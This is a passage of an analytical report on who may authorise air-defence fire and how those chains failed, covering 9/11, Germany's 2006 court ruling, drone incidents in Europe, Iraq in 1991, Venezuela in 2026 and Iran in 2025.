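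The drawback of this arrangement is that a commander who may need to act alone must hold everything required to issue a valid order, so an unauthorised order from that commander would look genuine to everyone below. A coded lock that only the president could open would prevent this, but the commander could then no longer act alone. It is also unclear how the president would take the authority back during a fast-moving crisis.

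Feaver and Geers think the case for pre-delegation is much stronger for air defence than for offensive weapons. A defensive missile is useful only for a very short time, and it would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, which puts less pressure on an enemy to escalate. This argument is persuasive for a war with the Soviet Union, but pre-delegation still endangered people beneath the explosion and the crew of any misidentified aircraft.

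The same trade-off runs through conventional air defence. The US Army's lost-contact rule favours "always", and Iran's rule in 2020 favoured "never".

One compromise was to divide the permission into stages. The *Request for Authority to Provide Atomic Weapons for U.K. Air Defense Forces* (1959), from Secretary of State Christian Herter and the Secretary of Defense, proposed letting British Lightning interceptors carry American Genie rockets. The aircraft could take off with them only during a high state of alert confirmed by the US commander in Europe or someone higher. They could fire only at a target the Royal Air Force had declared hostile, and only if that US commander or a representative confirmed the identification. Nobody would have had to reach the president, but an error by one air force would not have been enough to release a weapon.

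#### Taking the authority back

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed that a delegated power can be hard to withdraw once forces have organised around it. The rules for Florida allowed only conventional explosives against aircraft from Cuba. General John Gerhart, who commanded North American air defence, protested to the Joint Chiefs that he already had authority to use nuclear weapons in certain cases, and that most Nike-Hercules missile units had no conventional warheads.

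The Joint Chiefs confirmed the restriction for Florida, but allowed nuclear weapons if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" pointed to an attack. The next day a general in their war room asked whether Gerhart was right about the warheads. He was mostly right, since 34 sites had only two conventional warheads each. The battalion on its way to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, so it could follow the order. At most other sites, a similar order would have left the crews with almost nothing to fire. The documents suggest that senior officials learned this only during the crisis.

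Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, found that until October 1968 the standing instructions for a dead or missing president called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, whichever had attacked, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson's advisers told him these instructions were dangerous, and he changed them. The 1956 air defence authority was still in force then. Feaver and Geers write that the government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of its pre-delegations. The government retired the last nuclear air defence weapons in 1986.

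### The order of 11 September 2001

By 2001 the US military understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could order it to shoot down an airliner. On 11 September that year, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon. Passengers on a fourth, United Airlines Flight 93, fought back, and it crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the government, compared recordings, logs and testimony to establish what happened to the order to shoot.

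Two organisations had to cooperate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controlled civil air traffic and knew which flights were in trouble, while NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, controlled the fighters. NORAD's north-eastern sector headquarters, known as NEADS, directed the jets circling Washington, which had come from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia.

| Time | Event |
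|---|---|
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes |
| 10:07 | NEADS first hears that United 93 has been hijacked |
| Shortly after 10:10 | NEADS tells the Langley pilots they have no clearance to shoot |
| 10:10 to 10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney authorises fighters to engage an aircraft reported 80 miles from Washington |
| 10:14 to 10:19 | A White House officer repeatedly passes the authorisation to the Pentagon's command centre |
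| 10:18 | Cheney calls President George W. Bush, who confirms it |
| 10:31 | NORAD's regional commander has it sent out by instant message, and NEADS learns of it |
| 10:39 | Cheney tells the defense secretary that the pilots have the order |

The aircraft reported to be 80 miles away was United 93, which had crashed at least seven minutes earlier. The Secret Service, which protects the president, was getting its information from the FAA, which may have been watching the flight's projected path instead of its radar return.

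#### Who had authorised it

Cheney was not in the normal chain of command, which runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the military commander. He told the Commission that he was acting on an earlier call in which Bush had agreed to let pilots shoot if a plane would not divert. Bush remembered such a conversation, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, recalled hearing Cheney's side of one. But no document records the call, and two people taking notes nearby did not mention it. A White House official who had not heard about any earlier discussion suggested that Cheney confirm the order with Bush, which led to the call at 10:18. The Commission believed that the earlier call took place but acknowledged that the records were incomplete.

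Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was largely absent from the process. After the attack on the Pentagon he went outside to help the rescuers, and he did not reach the command centre until shortly before 10:30. He and Bush had spoken briefly soon after 10:00, but not about shooting down aircraft. The officials who needed to talk had survived and most were near a telephone, but the line between Bush's aircraft and the White House shelter kept cutting out. Officials had also set up separate conference calls without the right participants. The FAA joined the military's main call only after 48 minutes, and its representative knew nothing about the hijackings.

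#### Why the pilots did not receive it

The order became much looser as it passed from the White House to NORAD. The White House officer told the Pentagon that fighters could engage an inbound aircraft if they could verify that it was hijacked. By the time NORAD sent its message, fighters could shoot down "tracks of interest" that did not respond, a condition that Flight 655 had met in 1988.

The message caused confusion at NEADS. One controller reported that the director of operations was saying no, while the floor leadership read out that the vice president had cleared them to shoot. The NEADS commander did not pass the order on because he was unaware of its ramifications. The mission commander and the senior weapons director held it back because they were unsure how the pilots would, or should, act on it. The pilots were instead told to identify aircraft by type and tail number.

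The Langley pilots also lacked the context to understand an order to fire, because nobody had told them about the hijackings. Their leader saw the Pentagon burning and suspected a Russian cruise missile launched from the sea.

NORAD officials later maintained that they would have stopped United 93 if it had flown on, but the Commission doubted this. The flight would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before the shootdown authorisation arrived at NEADS. Commanders might have ordered a shootdown without it, but the Commission thought this unlikely because the decision was so grave and NORAD was so worried about making a mistake.

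#### Permission by another route

Other fighters over Washington did get permission to fire. They belonged to the District of Columbia Air National Guard at Andrews Air Force Base, just outside the city. One of their pilots, Heather Penney, recalled in an oral history published by Bunk that the unit did not report to NORAD.

The unit's commander, General David Wherley, had heard second-hand that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air, so he contacted the agency. An agent on the phone with him relayed instructions from a colleague on another line at the White House, who said they came from Cheney. Wherley was to protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. He translated this into the military term "weapons free", which he explained left the decision to shoot with the lead pilot. The jets that took off from 10:42 onwards flew under that rule.

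Two groups of American fighters were now circling the same city under very different rules. The Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters or the Pentagon's command centre knew about the second group that morning. Bush and Cheney said they had not known about it either.

This improvised chain was shorter and faster than the official one, but it bypassed the people tracking the other fighters. It was also dangerous. At about 10:30, people in the White House shelter heard a report of another hijacked aircraft 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again gave authority to engage what turned out to be a medical helicopter. The first weapons-free jets took off about ten minutes later.

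Every order to shoot came after 10:03, when no hijacked aircraft remained in the air. The hesitation at NEADS therefore did no harm, and if the Andrews pilots had used their permission to fire, they could only have killed innocent people. Nobody involved could have known this, and if there had been a fifth hijacking, hesitation might have led to deaths that permission to fire could have prevented.

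### The German court's ruling of 2006

The American leaders largely agreed in principle that they would have a hijacked airliner shot down if it was about to hit a city. Germany wrote a similar power into law, but its highest court struck down the provision.

In January 2003 a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into a skyscraper. The German parliament responded with the Aviation Security Act, which took effect in 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone intended to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. Only the defence minister, or the minister's deputy in the cabinet, could give the order.

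The Federal Constitutional Court declared this provision void on 15 February 2006, for two reasons. First, the constitution let the armed forces help the police in a disaster, but the court held at that time that they could not use specifically military weapons to do so. The second and better-known reason was that the state would violate the human dignity of innocent passengers and crew if it killed them to save others, because it would be treating them as mere objects.

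The government's side argued that the people on board would die within minutes anyway, while those on the ground could still live. The court answered that human life has the same protection however long it is likely to last, and it rejected the idea that passengers consent to such a death by boarding. It also doubted the argument's factual premise, because officials on the ground would often have to decide in a hurry, on uncertain information, whether the aircraft was really a weapon and whether the people on board were past saving. The events of 11 September support that doubt, since American officials mistook both a crashed airliner and a medical helicopter for approaching attackers.

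The ruling removes a defence that might save people on the ground. Defence Minister Franz Josef Jung said in 2007 that he would order a shootdown anyway, arguing that an emergency could override the law. Such an order would force a fighter pilot to choose between the minister's order and the constitution.

The court relaxed its first objection in 2012, when it allowed the use of military weapons in emergencies of catastrophic proportions. In 2013, however, it held that in an emergency affecting more than one German state, the federal government had to decide as a body, and the defence minister could not decide alone even in urgent cases. The dignity ruling still applies to airliners with innocent people on board, but it never covered aircraft carrying only attackers or no one.

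### European rules for drones in peacetime

About 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down. The drones carried no one, so the German court's objection about passengers did not apply. Governments had to decide who could order fire in peacetime, and how quickly. Poland, Lithuania and Germany were still revising their rules at the end of 2025, so the authority may have moved again since then.

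In Poland, the operational commander of the armed forces, a general, made the decision that night, not the prime minister. The legal position on airliners was different because Poland's constitutional court had struck down a law on shooting down civil aircraft in 2008. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said later in September that Poland would shoot down objects that clearly violated its airspace, but would think harder about ambiguous cases. Shooting at a drone can also hurt people on the ground. Polish press reports attributed the damage to a house in Wyryki to a missile from one of the defending jets.

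In July 2025 a drone carrying explosives flew into Lithuania from Belarus and came down at a military training area. On 23 September parliament gave the armed forces wider powers to shoot down drones that violated the country's airspace. These powers save time only if someone near the radar is also allowed to use them. Lithuania has no fighters of its own, so the jet best placed to fire often belongs to an ally and flies under NATO command, within limits set by that ally's government.

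Germany started from a more restrictive position. Under the Aviation Security Act, armed forces helping the police could force an aircraft away, make it land, threaten to shoot or fire warning shots, but could not shoot it down. In January 2025 the cabinet backed an amendment to let them fire at drones, but the parliamentary term ended before it became law. That October the next government approved a bill giving the federal police explicit powers to bring drones down, and the interior minister wanted the armed forces to deal with the more capable ones.

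Under this division, someone must decide which kind of drone it is before anyone knows who may shoot at it. The 2013 ruling adds a further difficulty, because the whole government must act if an incident is serious enough to count as an emergency in several states. On 11 September, Cheney's authorisation took 16 to 21 minutes to reach NEADS, during which a drone flying at 180 km/h would cover about 50 to 60 km.

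## Iraq in 1991 and Venezuela in 2026: networks that stopped working together

Missile crews in Iraq in January 1991 and in Venezuela in January 2026 had less reason to hesitate than officials deciding whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner or a stray drone, because foreign forces were attacking their countries. Yet their radar-guided missiles did the attackers little harm, even though many of the weapons had not been destroyed. One possible explanation is that the attackers had cut the crews off from the people who could authorise fire.

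A launcher that did not fire is weak evidence that the authorisation chain failed, because from outside it looks the same whether it was broken, lacked an air picture or was waiting for orders. Blaming the chain requires evidence that the weapon worked and that the crew had a usable air picture, or at least a target they could aim at, since otherwise an order to fire would have changed nothing. It also requires evidence that the crew held fire because they lacked permission, not because they were afraid, had orders to stay out of the fight or saw nothing to shoot at.

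The third condition is the hardest to prove, because doing so usually requires records from the defenders' side. The 9/11 Commission had such records for the fighters over Washington, but very few are public for Iraq or Venezuela.

### How Kari joined Iraq's defences

Iraq's air defence network was called Kari, the French name for Iraq spelled backwards. The French company Thomson-CSF built it, and Iraq declared it fully operational in 1987. The fullest American account is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which a team of civilian and military analysts wrote without access to Iraqi records.

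Some 500 radars at about 100 sites, along with visual observers, reported to intercept operations centres. These passed the information up to sector operations centres, four in Iraq and a fifth in occupied Kuwait. A national centre in Baghdad made the most important decisions. Orders came back down the same way. An intercept centre, directed by its sector centre, guided fighters towards the enemy and assigned targets to missile batteries.

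Kari carried both the air picture and the orders to engage, so an attack on it could cut a battery off from both at once. Iraq housed the centres in hardened shelters and connected them by landline and microwave radio, with equipment that could switch between the two. Most of Iraq's roughly 8,000 anti-aircraft guns depended on the network much less, because their crews fired barrages in preset directions.

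Kari's designers had expected modest raids from Iran in the east or Israel in the west. Coverage towards Saudi Arabia was weak, and the layout of two sectors left a gap that led straight to Baghdad. Colonel Mandeep Singh writes in *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* that Kari could manage only 20 to 40 hostile aircraft.

The American-led coalition sent far more than that on the first night of the war, 17 January 1991. *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, records 167 aircraft attacking 18 radars and command centres that night, not counting the F-117 stealth bombers. They did not all arrive at once, but Kari would probably have been overloaded even if every centre had survived.

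### What the batteries could do alone

Some of the centres stopped working without much physical damage. Two laser-guided bombs hit the sector centre at Tallil, in southern Iraq, on the first day, and a third followed the next day. American inspectors who visited after the war found that no bomb had penetrated the operations area, but the staff appeared to have left soon after the first attacks. The Iraqis also seem to have abandoned the centre in Kuwait early. By the end of the second week, according to Singh, only three of 16 intercept centres were fully operational.

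The U.S. Air Force found that some communication links between Kari's centres probably worked until the end of the war, but they became less useful as the coalition destroyed the radars whose information they carried.

A battery cut off from Kari could still fight with its own radar, but switching the radar on was dangerous because coalition aircraft carried anti-radiation missiles. In an intact network, a battery can use other radars to locate targets, so it needs its own only briefly. A battery working alone has to search with its own radar, which gives the enemy longer to find it.

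Iraqi crews found partial ways round this. Singh describes local back-up networks in which observers reported sightings by field telephone and wire, so local defences could operate without the central network. Crews switched on a radar for about 15 seconds at a time to measure an aircraft's height, and sometimes aimed their missiles optically. Often they launched without guidance. Iraq fired nearly 480 radar-guided missiles in the last four weeks of the war, but coalition aircrews judged that only about 15 per cent were being guided, and pilots could easily avoid the rest.

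Coalition losses reflect the change. The daily rates below come from GAO's counts of aircraft lost or damaged in combat.

| Aircraft lost or damaged per day | First 5 days | Next 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| By radar-guided missiles | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| By everything else | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Total | 6.2 | 1.45 |

The toll from radar-guided missiles fell by 93 per cent, and the toll from other causes by 70 per cent. Part of the overall fall was unrelated to Kari, because most coalition pilots stopped flying low after the first few days, which put them above the reach of most guns and shoulder-fired missiles. But flying higher should have made them easier targets for radar-guided missiles, which Iraq had intended for medium and high altitudes. The steeper fall in the toll from radar-guided missiles is therefore good evidence that the attacks on Kari and the radars were working, though it does not show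 how much each contributed.

### How much the loss of the centres mattered

Lockheed, which made the F-117, claimed after the war that its aircraft had "collapsed Saddam Hussein's air defense system" on the first night. GAO found that the evidence did not support this. The F-117s had hit only nine of their 15 air defence targets, and the national centre in Baghdad was not among the nine. Intelligence analysts assessed 11 of the 15 and judged that eight were still functioning. On the third day, US Air Force intelligence described the network as "crippled but information is still being passed", and on the fifth as "down but not out".

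The count of eight may overstate how well Kari was working. A centre can look serviceable from the air after its staff have fled, as they apparently had at Tallil, and the American planners were trying more to stop the centres from working than to demolish them. The daily intelligence reports are better evidence for a slower decline, because they describe what the network was still doing.

Northern Iraq offers a rough comparison, since the sector centre at Kirkuk was probably never out of action for more than a few days. Singh counts 16 missile batteries around Kirkuk and Mosul, but the American aircraft that attacked northern and central Iraq from Turkey suffered no losses. The U.S. Air Force calls this suggestive and notes that other factors were at work, including attacks on the missile radars. If a sector with a working centre shot down no aircraft, the loss of the centres elsewhere is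 unlikely to be the main reason for Iraq's failure.

Historians also disagree about how thoroughly the coalition suppressed the defences. Thomas Withington, writing on the website Balloons to Drones, attributes the outcome to the coalition's "electromagnetic supremacy", its control of the radio spectrum that radars and communications depend on. Singh, an Indian air defence veteran, replied on the same site that Kari was much weaker to begin with than American officials suggested, and that the coalition never put Iraq's defences out of action.

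Singh is right that Iraq's air defences remained dangerous. Of the 86 coalition aircraft that Iraq shot down or damaged, 21 were hit in the final week. But guns and heat-seeking missiles, which had never depended on the Kari network, caused most of the damage that week. Their success shows that Iraqi soldiers kept fighting, but not that the network still worked.

#### Permission in Iraq

Iraq's missile crews kept launching for six weeks, so their case does not meet the third condition for blaming the authorisation chain. Either permission was reaching them, perhaps through the local networks, or they were firing without it. They lacked a shared air picture and a safe way to use their radars. Individual batteries may have held fire while waiting for an order, but only Iraqi records or testimony could show this.

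The fighter pilots look like better candidates, because they depended heavily on ground controllers. Coalition pilots reported that most of the Iraqis they shot down hardly manoeuvred and seemed unaware of what was happening around them. By the second week, the Iraqi air force had almost stopped flying combat missions.

But lost contact only partly explains this. Iraqi pilots had also avoided air combat during the war with Iran in the 1980s, when Kari was not under attack on this scale. Saddam Hussein had said in 1980 that he would keep his air force in reserve, and in 1991 Iraq put most of its combat aircraft into shelters it believed to be bombproof. When the coalition began destroying the shelters, more than 100 aircraft fled to Iran. An air force can look paralysed while its chain of command still works, if its leaders are keeping it on the ground to preserve it.

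### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026, US special forces flew into Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. The US used more than 150 aircraft and lost none, although gunfire damaged one helicopter and wounded its pilot, according to *The Geopolitics of Maduro's Capture* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Venezuela's air defences appeared strong. In 2009 the country had announced the purchase of two Russian missile systems, the long-range S-300 and the medium-range Buk-M2. *Russia's fearsome arsenal fizzled in Venezuela*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Deccan Herald, examines why they failed. It uses claims by US officials and the Times's own study of photographs, videos and satellite images. The officials' claims and the Times's study support different conclusions.

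#### What US officials said

The officials said that the S-300s and Buks were not connected to radar when the American helicopters arrived. Four current and former officials said that Venezuela lacked the spare parts and technical knowledge to maintain or operate the systems. Former officials and analysts said the systems might not have worked for years. Two former officials suggested that Russia had let the equipment decay on purpose, to avoid a confrontation if Venezuela shot down an American aircraft. They offered no public evidence, and Russia's shortage of parts and technicians during its war in Ukraine is a simpler explanation.

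"Not connected to radar" could mean several things. The Moscow Times' *Russian Air Defenses in Venezuela Failed During U.S. Operation* (2026), summarising the same investigation, reports that the systems were also not networked with one another. A battery outside a network can still fight if its own radar works, as the lone Buk launcher that shot down Flight MH17 showed. If Venezuela's launchers lacked only the network, they were in much the same position as Iraq's isolated batteries. If their own radars were not working either, permission to fire would have been useless.

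The four officials spoke anonymously about sensitive intelligence, so outsiders cannot check their claims. They were probably not boasting, since they emphasised Venezuelan neglect more than American skill. But their account embarrasses Russia and draws attention away from whatever methods US forces used.

#### What the images show

The newspaper's images cover four places where US forces struck Buk equipment:

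- **La Guaira**, a port north of Caracas: a burned-out launcher and what looked like missile debris, among wrecked warehouses.
- **Catia La Mar**, a few miles away: launchers and a command vehicle in bombed warehouses.
- **La Carlota**, an air base in the capital: a destroyed launcher.
- **Higuerote**, an airport on the coast to the east: a destroyed launcher.

The equipment in the warehouses at Catia La Mar was probably in storage and could not have fired that night even if ordered to. The launcher at La Guaira, however, may have been deployed. The debris there lay between two warehouses, where a Buk had reportedly been standing, according to CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*.

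The launchers at La Carlota and Higuerote had at least left storage. CSIS found them in the open without camouflage, which suggests poor preparation after months of American threats. But images cannot show whether a launcher had a crew, a working radar or a data link, so they neither confirm nor refute what the officials said about connections. The newspaper's images show only Buks, so its account of the S-300s depends on the officials.

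CSIS adds that many air defence sites were untouched. US forces attacked only enough of them to open a corridor for the helicopters. They also spared the regular forces' headquarters, whereas Israel had killed senior Iranian commanders the year before. Destruction therefore cannot explain why the untouched sites did not fire, but many may have had no American aircraft within range.

### Jamming, cyber operations and surprise

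Analysts who emphasise electronic warfare assume that at least some Venezuelan radars were on. In Army Technology (2026), Callum Kaye of the data company GlobalData says that jamming made the S-300's operators increase their radars' power, which gave away their positions to anti-radiation missiles. This is hard to reconcile with the officials' account, or with what the Venezuelan military analyst Yaser Trujillo told the New York Times, that the detection radar had not been activated. They could all be right if they describe different radars.

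There is physical evidence that the Americans used anti-radiation missiles. According to CSIS, the investigative group Bellingcat found that one had exploded near an apartment block in Catia La Mar and killed a woman. The explosion does not prove a radar was transmitting there, because aircrews sometimes fire these missiles as a precaution, as they did over Baghdad in 1991.

The evidence for a cyber attack is thinner and comes mainly from US leaders. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies had helped "create a pathway" for the force. President Trump said that "a certain expertise" had turned off the lights in Caracas. An expert quoted by The Kyiv Independent went further and credited Cyber Command with a major role in neutralising the air defences.

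Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues in the institute's *Layered Ambiguity* that outsiders cannot establish what Cyber Command did. It may have gathered intelligence, disrupted systems or both. Venezuela's power grid had been failing for years, and the Americans may have used bombs that short-circuit power lines. Hurel also points out that a blackout alone would not explain the raid's success, since US forces could disable air defences by jamming or bombing whether or not the city had power.

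CSIS comes closest to blaming the authorisation chain. It says that electronic warfare, and possibly cyber attack, had heavily degraded Venezuelan command and control, which "failed to react until it was too late". US forces also struck communications equipment at El Volcán, near Caracas, which makes the claim plausible. But satellite images cannot show when a commander learned of the raid or what orders he gave.

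Surprise would cause the same delay even if every link worked, because a crew that did not know the helicopters were coming would have no reason to ask for permission to fire. Caine said that the force had completely kept the element of surprise. The mountains around Caracas could have hidden low-flying helicopters from radars outside the city, and CSIS suggests that Venezuela may not have managed to network its Chinese warning radars with its Russian missiles.

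### The missiles that needed no network

If disconnected radars had been the only problem, Venezuela's shoulder-fired missiles should still have threatened the helicopters, because one person can aim such a missile by eye without a radar or a data link. In October 2025, Maduro had boasted that Venezuela had at least 5,000 Igla-S missiles and said that soldiers had taken them to key positions.

Soldiers hardly used their missiles. The New York Times found several videos of what seems to be a single launch, which drew intense fire from US aircraft. Two US officials suggested that this response discouraged other soldiers from shooting. That is plausible for soldiers who saw the response, but less so for those elsewhere in the city. Others may have been asleep, without a missile nearby or unable to see a helicopter in the dark.

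Some may also have been waiting for an order. If the authorisation chain failed anywhere in Venezuela, it was most likely here, because the first two conditions are easiest to meet when a soldier has a working missile and can see the target. Neither the New York Times nor CSIS cites a Venezuelan soldier who asked for permission and got no answer, or a rule requiring permission. Testimony from these soldiers, or the orders they had that night, would be better evidence about the chain than more pictures of wrecked launchers.

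## Iran in 2025 and 2026: the killing of commanders

US forces spared the regular military's headquarters in Venezuela, but in Iran, Israel attacked the commanders first. On 13 June 2025 it opened a 12-day war by killing Iran's most senior officers. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a second war by killing the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and dozens of officials. Strategists call this decapitation, an attack meant to disable a force by killing its leaders or destroying its headquarters.

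Iran's air defences achieved very little in the first war, but most of the evidence suggests that the killing of commanders was not the main cause. Iran International's *Israeli covert ops and airstrikes crippled Iran's ability to respond swiftly* reports that an Israeli official told the news site Axios there had been "nobody to give the order". The official was talking about an order to attack Israel, not an order for air-defence batteries to fire at Israeli aircraft.

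### Who commanded Iran's air defences

The regular army and the IRGC both have air defence units. The army's units form a separate service, the Air Defence Force, while the IRGC's belong to its Aerospace Force, which also operates ballistic missiles and attack drones. In June 2025 the Aerospace Force's commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, was therefore responsible both for striking Israel and for part of the defence against Israeli aircraft. He had also held the post when an IRGC crew shot down Flight PS752.

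A joint air defence headquarters called Khatam al-Anbiya coordinates the two forces. Brigadier General Alireza Sabahi-Fard became its head in February 2025 and kept his existing command of the army's Air Defence Force, according to Iran International, a news channel based outside Iran. Iran also had a separate Khatam al-Anbiya Central Headquarters, which directed joint operations in wartime. Israel killed two successive commanders of the Central Headquarters in June 2025, but neither ran air defence.

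Much less is known about how permission to fire reached a battery. V.K. Saxena, a retired Indian air defence general, notes in *Iranian Air Defences* that little has come out about the links between Iran's higher headquarters and its weapons. He infers from the speed of Israel's success that the command network must have been poor. That may be true, but the result of the battle cannot show which part of the system failed.

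### The bunker and the empty posts

The first Israeli aircraft struck at about 3 a.m. Israeli time on 13 June 2025. By 6:25 they had reportedly completed five waves of attacks. About 200 fighters took part in the initial attacks and used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets, according to *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, a study from the US Foreign Policy Research Institute. The dead included the three most senior officers in the country: Mohammad Bagheri, chief of the General Staff; Hossein Salami, head of the IRGC; and Gholam-Ali Rashid, commander of the Central Headquarters.

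Hajizadeh died in an underground command centre. The Israeli military said that the Aerospace Force's senior commanders had gathered there to prepare an attack on Israel, as AFP's *Israel says killed most of Iran Guards' air force leadership* (2025) reported. An emergency protocol meant to keep command working in a crisis had brought much of the command together in one room. According to the Axios account, Israeli intelligence knew both the protocol and the bunker's location.

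Reports differ on who else was in the bunker. Axios listed the heads of the drone and air defence programmes. The Israeli statement listed the drone commander and the chief of the "aerial command", who may be the air defence head Axios listed. FPRI says the commanders of the Aerospace Force's missile, drone and air defence branches died that day, but does not place them all in the bunker. Israel's defence ministry first announced that Israel had killed most of the force's leadership, but the military then claimed only several senior commanders.

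Sabahi-Fard, the head of national air defence, survived and appears to have kept his post until December. Iran then replaced him with his deputy, Brigadier General Alireza Elhami, and gave no official reason, according to The National's *Iran appoints new military commanders months after war with Israel* (2025). So the IRGC lost its air defence commander on the first morning, while the army's air defence force and the joint headquarters kept theirs.

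Iran filled at least one of the top posts within hours, when Ali Shadmani took over the Central Headquarters on the day Rashid died. Israel killed Shadmani in a Tehran command centre on the night of 16 to 17 June. A quick appointment restores the chain of command, but only for a few days if the enemy can locate the new commander as easily as the old one. It is less clear how soon anyone took over the IRGC's air defence branch, the vacancy that matters most for this report.

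### What the killings delayed

According to assessments cited by Axios, Israel aimed to prevent an immediate salvo of 300 to 500 ballistic missiles. Iran instead responded some hours later with about 100 drones, most of which the defenders intercepted. Despite any confusion in Tehran, someone had still ordered a response. The killings could well have caused part of the delay, but the evidence for this comes from an anonymous official speaking for Israel, and Israeli aircraft and saboteurs were also destroying missile launchers at the time.

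Iran went on to fire some 550 missiles at Israel, about 46 a day, according to *La fureur tombée du ciel* (Noël and Tenenbaum, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri. None of its salvos matched the one it had fired in October 2024. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), by Sam Lair, attributes the smaller and less organised salvos to Israel's attacks on launchers and on the entrances to underground missile bases. Lair argues that the failure of Iran's air defences helped cripple the missile force, because launchers had no protection once they left their tunnels.

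### Why the batteries did so little in June 2025

Videos from the war show Iranian anti-aircraft guns firing, but FPRI found surface-to-air missiles "notably absent". Israel lost no crewed aircraft. Lair credits the defences with shooting down one Israeli drone and possibly one American cruise missile, though the missile more likely crashed on its own.

Iranian officers give a very different account. Brigadier General Reza Khajeh, the army Air Defence Force's deputy commander for operations, said that Iran had shot down 196 aircraft and drones and that the joint network had never stopped operating, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran Air Defenses Downed 196 Israeli Aircraft in 12-Day War, Commander Says* (2025). The figure of 196 is hard to believe given how little wreckage Iran has shown. The claim about the network could still be true, since a network can keep operating while hitting almost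 no targets.

As in Iraq and Venezuela, it is hard to blame the failure of Iran's air defence on the loss of commanders, because many batteries had probably already lost their weapons or their air picture.

#### Losses before the war

Israel had been dismantling Iran's air defences for more than a year. In April 2024 it hit the radar of an S-300 battery near Isfahan. Iran had bought four S-300 batteries from Russia by Lair's count; Noël and Tenenbaum give 16, possibly counting smaller units. In October 2024 Israel attacked two early-warning radars near the Iraqi border and more air defence sites. Anonymous Israeli and American officials then claimed that no S-300s were left. Lair found little hard evidence for this, but most of the S-300 sites were empty afterwards.

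The October 2024 attack is also the best evidence against the decapitation theory. Bagheri, Salami, Rashid and Hajizadeh were all alive and in their posts that night, and the air defences still failed. Saxena calls June 2025 a repeat of October 2024. Since the defences had already failed that badly with their commanders alive, the killings are not needed to explain why they failed again in June with fewer radars and missiles.

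#### Links, radars and jamming

Even the intact parts of the network may not have worked together well. Shortly before the war, analysts at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies examined footage from an air defence command centre near the nuclear site at Natanz. According to FPRI, they concluded that the early-warning radars were poorly connected to the missile batteries, so information had to pass from one system to another, with delay and uncertainty at each step. This gap was especially damaging because Iran relied on those radars to detect stealth aircraft. One command centre may not represent the whole country, but a site as sensitive as Natanz presumably had some of the better equipment.

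Israel destroyed more early-warning radars in its opening strikes. Losing even a few radars in mountainous country can leave large blind areas, because ridges block the view of those that remain, according to Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *The Evolution of Iran's Asymmetric Air Defence Strategy*. The paper also reports that improved jamming equipment on Israeli fighters helped defeat the radars that were still on. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had also hidden drones and other weapons inside Iran. Its agents used them against air defence sites on the first night, so a crew could lose its launcher before seeing any aircraft.

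The age of Iran's air defences made all of this worse. Saxena dates the S-300's basic design to 1978 and most of Iran's other missile systems to the 1980s and 1990s. He also finds that Iran had almost no equipment designed to detect or stop small drones, which were among the weapons the saboteurs used. But age cannot be the whole explanation, because the Khordad-15 and Bavar-373, two long-range systems Iran built itself, were only a few years old.

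Former president Hassan Rouhani, who commanded Iran's air defences from 1985 to 1991, gave another explanation in December 2025. He said the United States and Israel controlled the airspace of Iraq, Syria, Lebanon and Jordan, so Iran's skies had become "completely safe for the enemy". Syria's government had fallen a year earlier, which opened a route for Israeli aircraft and their tankers.

#### The case for a broken chain

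The Al Jazeera Centre for Studies comes closest to blaming the disruption of command. It says strikes on command posts cut communications and ended coordination between units, leaving batteries "isolated and blinded". It cites no Iranian records or testimony, and a blinded battery could not have used permission to fire even if it had received it.

In 2020, Iranian air defence crews who lost contact with their command were under orders to hold fire. If that rule still applied in June 2025, which published accounts do not settle, lost contact could by itself have kept working launchers from firing. A crew has to reach a duty officer at a control post. Killing the head of the Aerospace Force would not stop that officer from answering, but bombing the control post would. Israel hit more than 20 command centres in Tehran on the night of 15 to 16 June alone, so the destruction of headquarters is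 a more plausible reason for launchers not firing than the deaths of generals.

Israel's spokesman, Brigadier General Effie Defrin, said that on that night aircraft first struck the air defences protecting the area and then attacked the command centres. On that occasion, at least, Israel disabled air-defence batteries to reach commanders.

The pace of recovery also suggests that equipment mattered more than commanders. Ukraine had partly rebuilt its air defence network by the ninth day of Russia's invasion in 2022, according to CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*, whereas Israel flew freely over Iran throughout the 12 days. Iran could replace a general in a day, and it also replaced damaged air defence equipment from stores, according to Mahmoud Mousavi, the regular army's deputy for operations, but any replacements did not stop the attacks.

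Iran may have kept some batteries inactive on purpose. Analysts widely believe that it dispersed its surviving systems and hid them in hardened shelters, according to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies.

### The second decapitation

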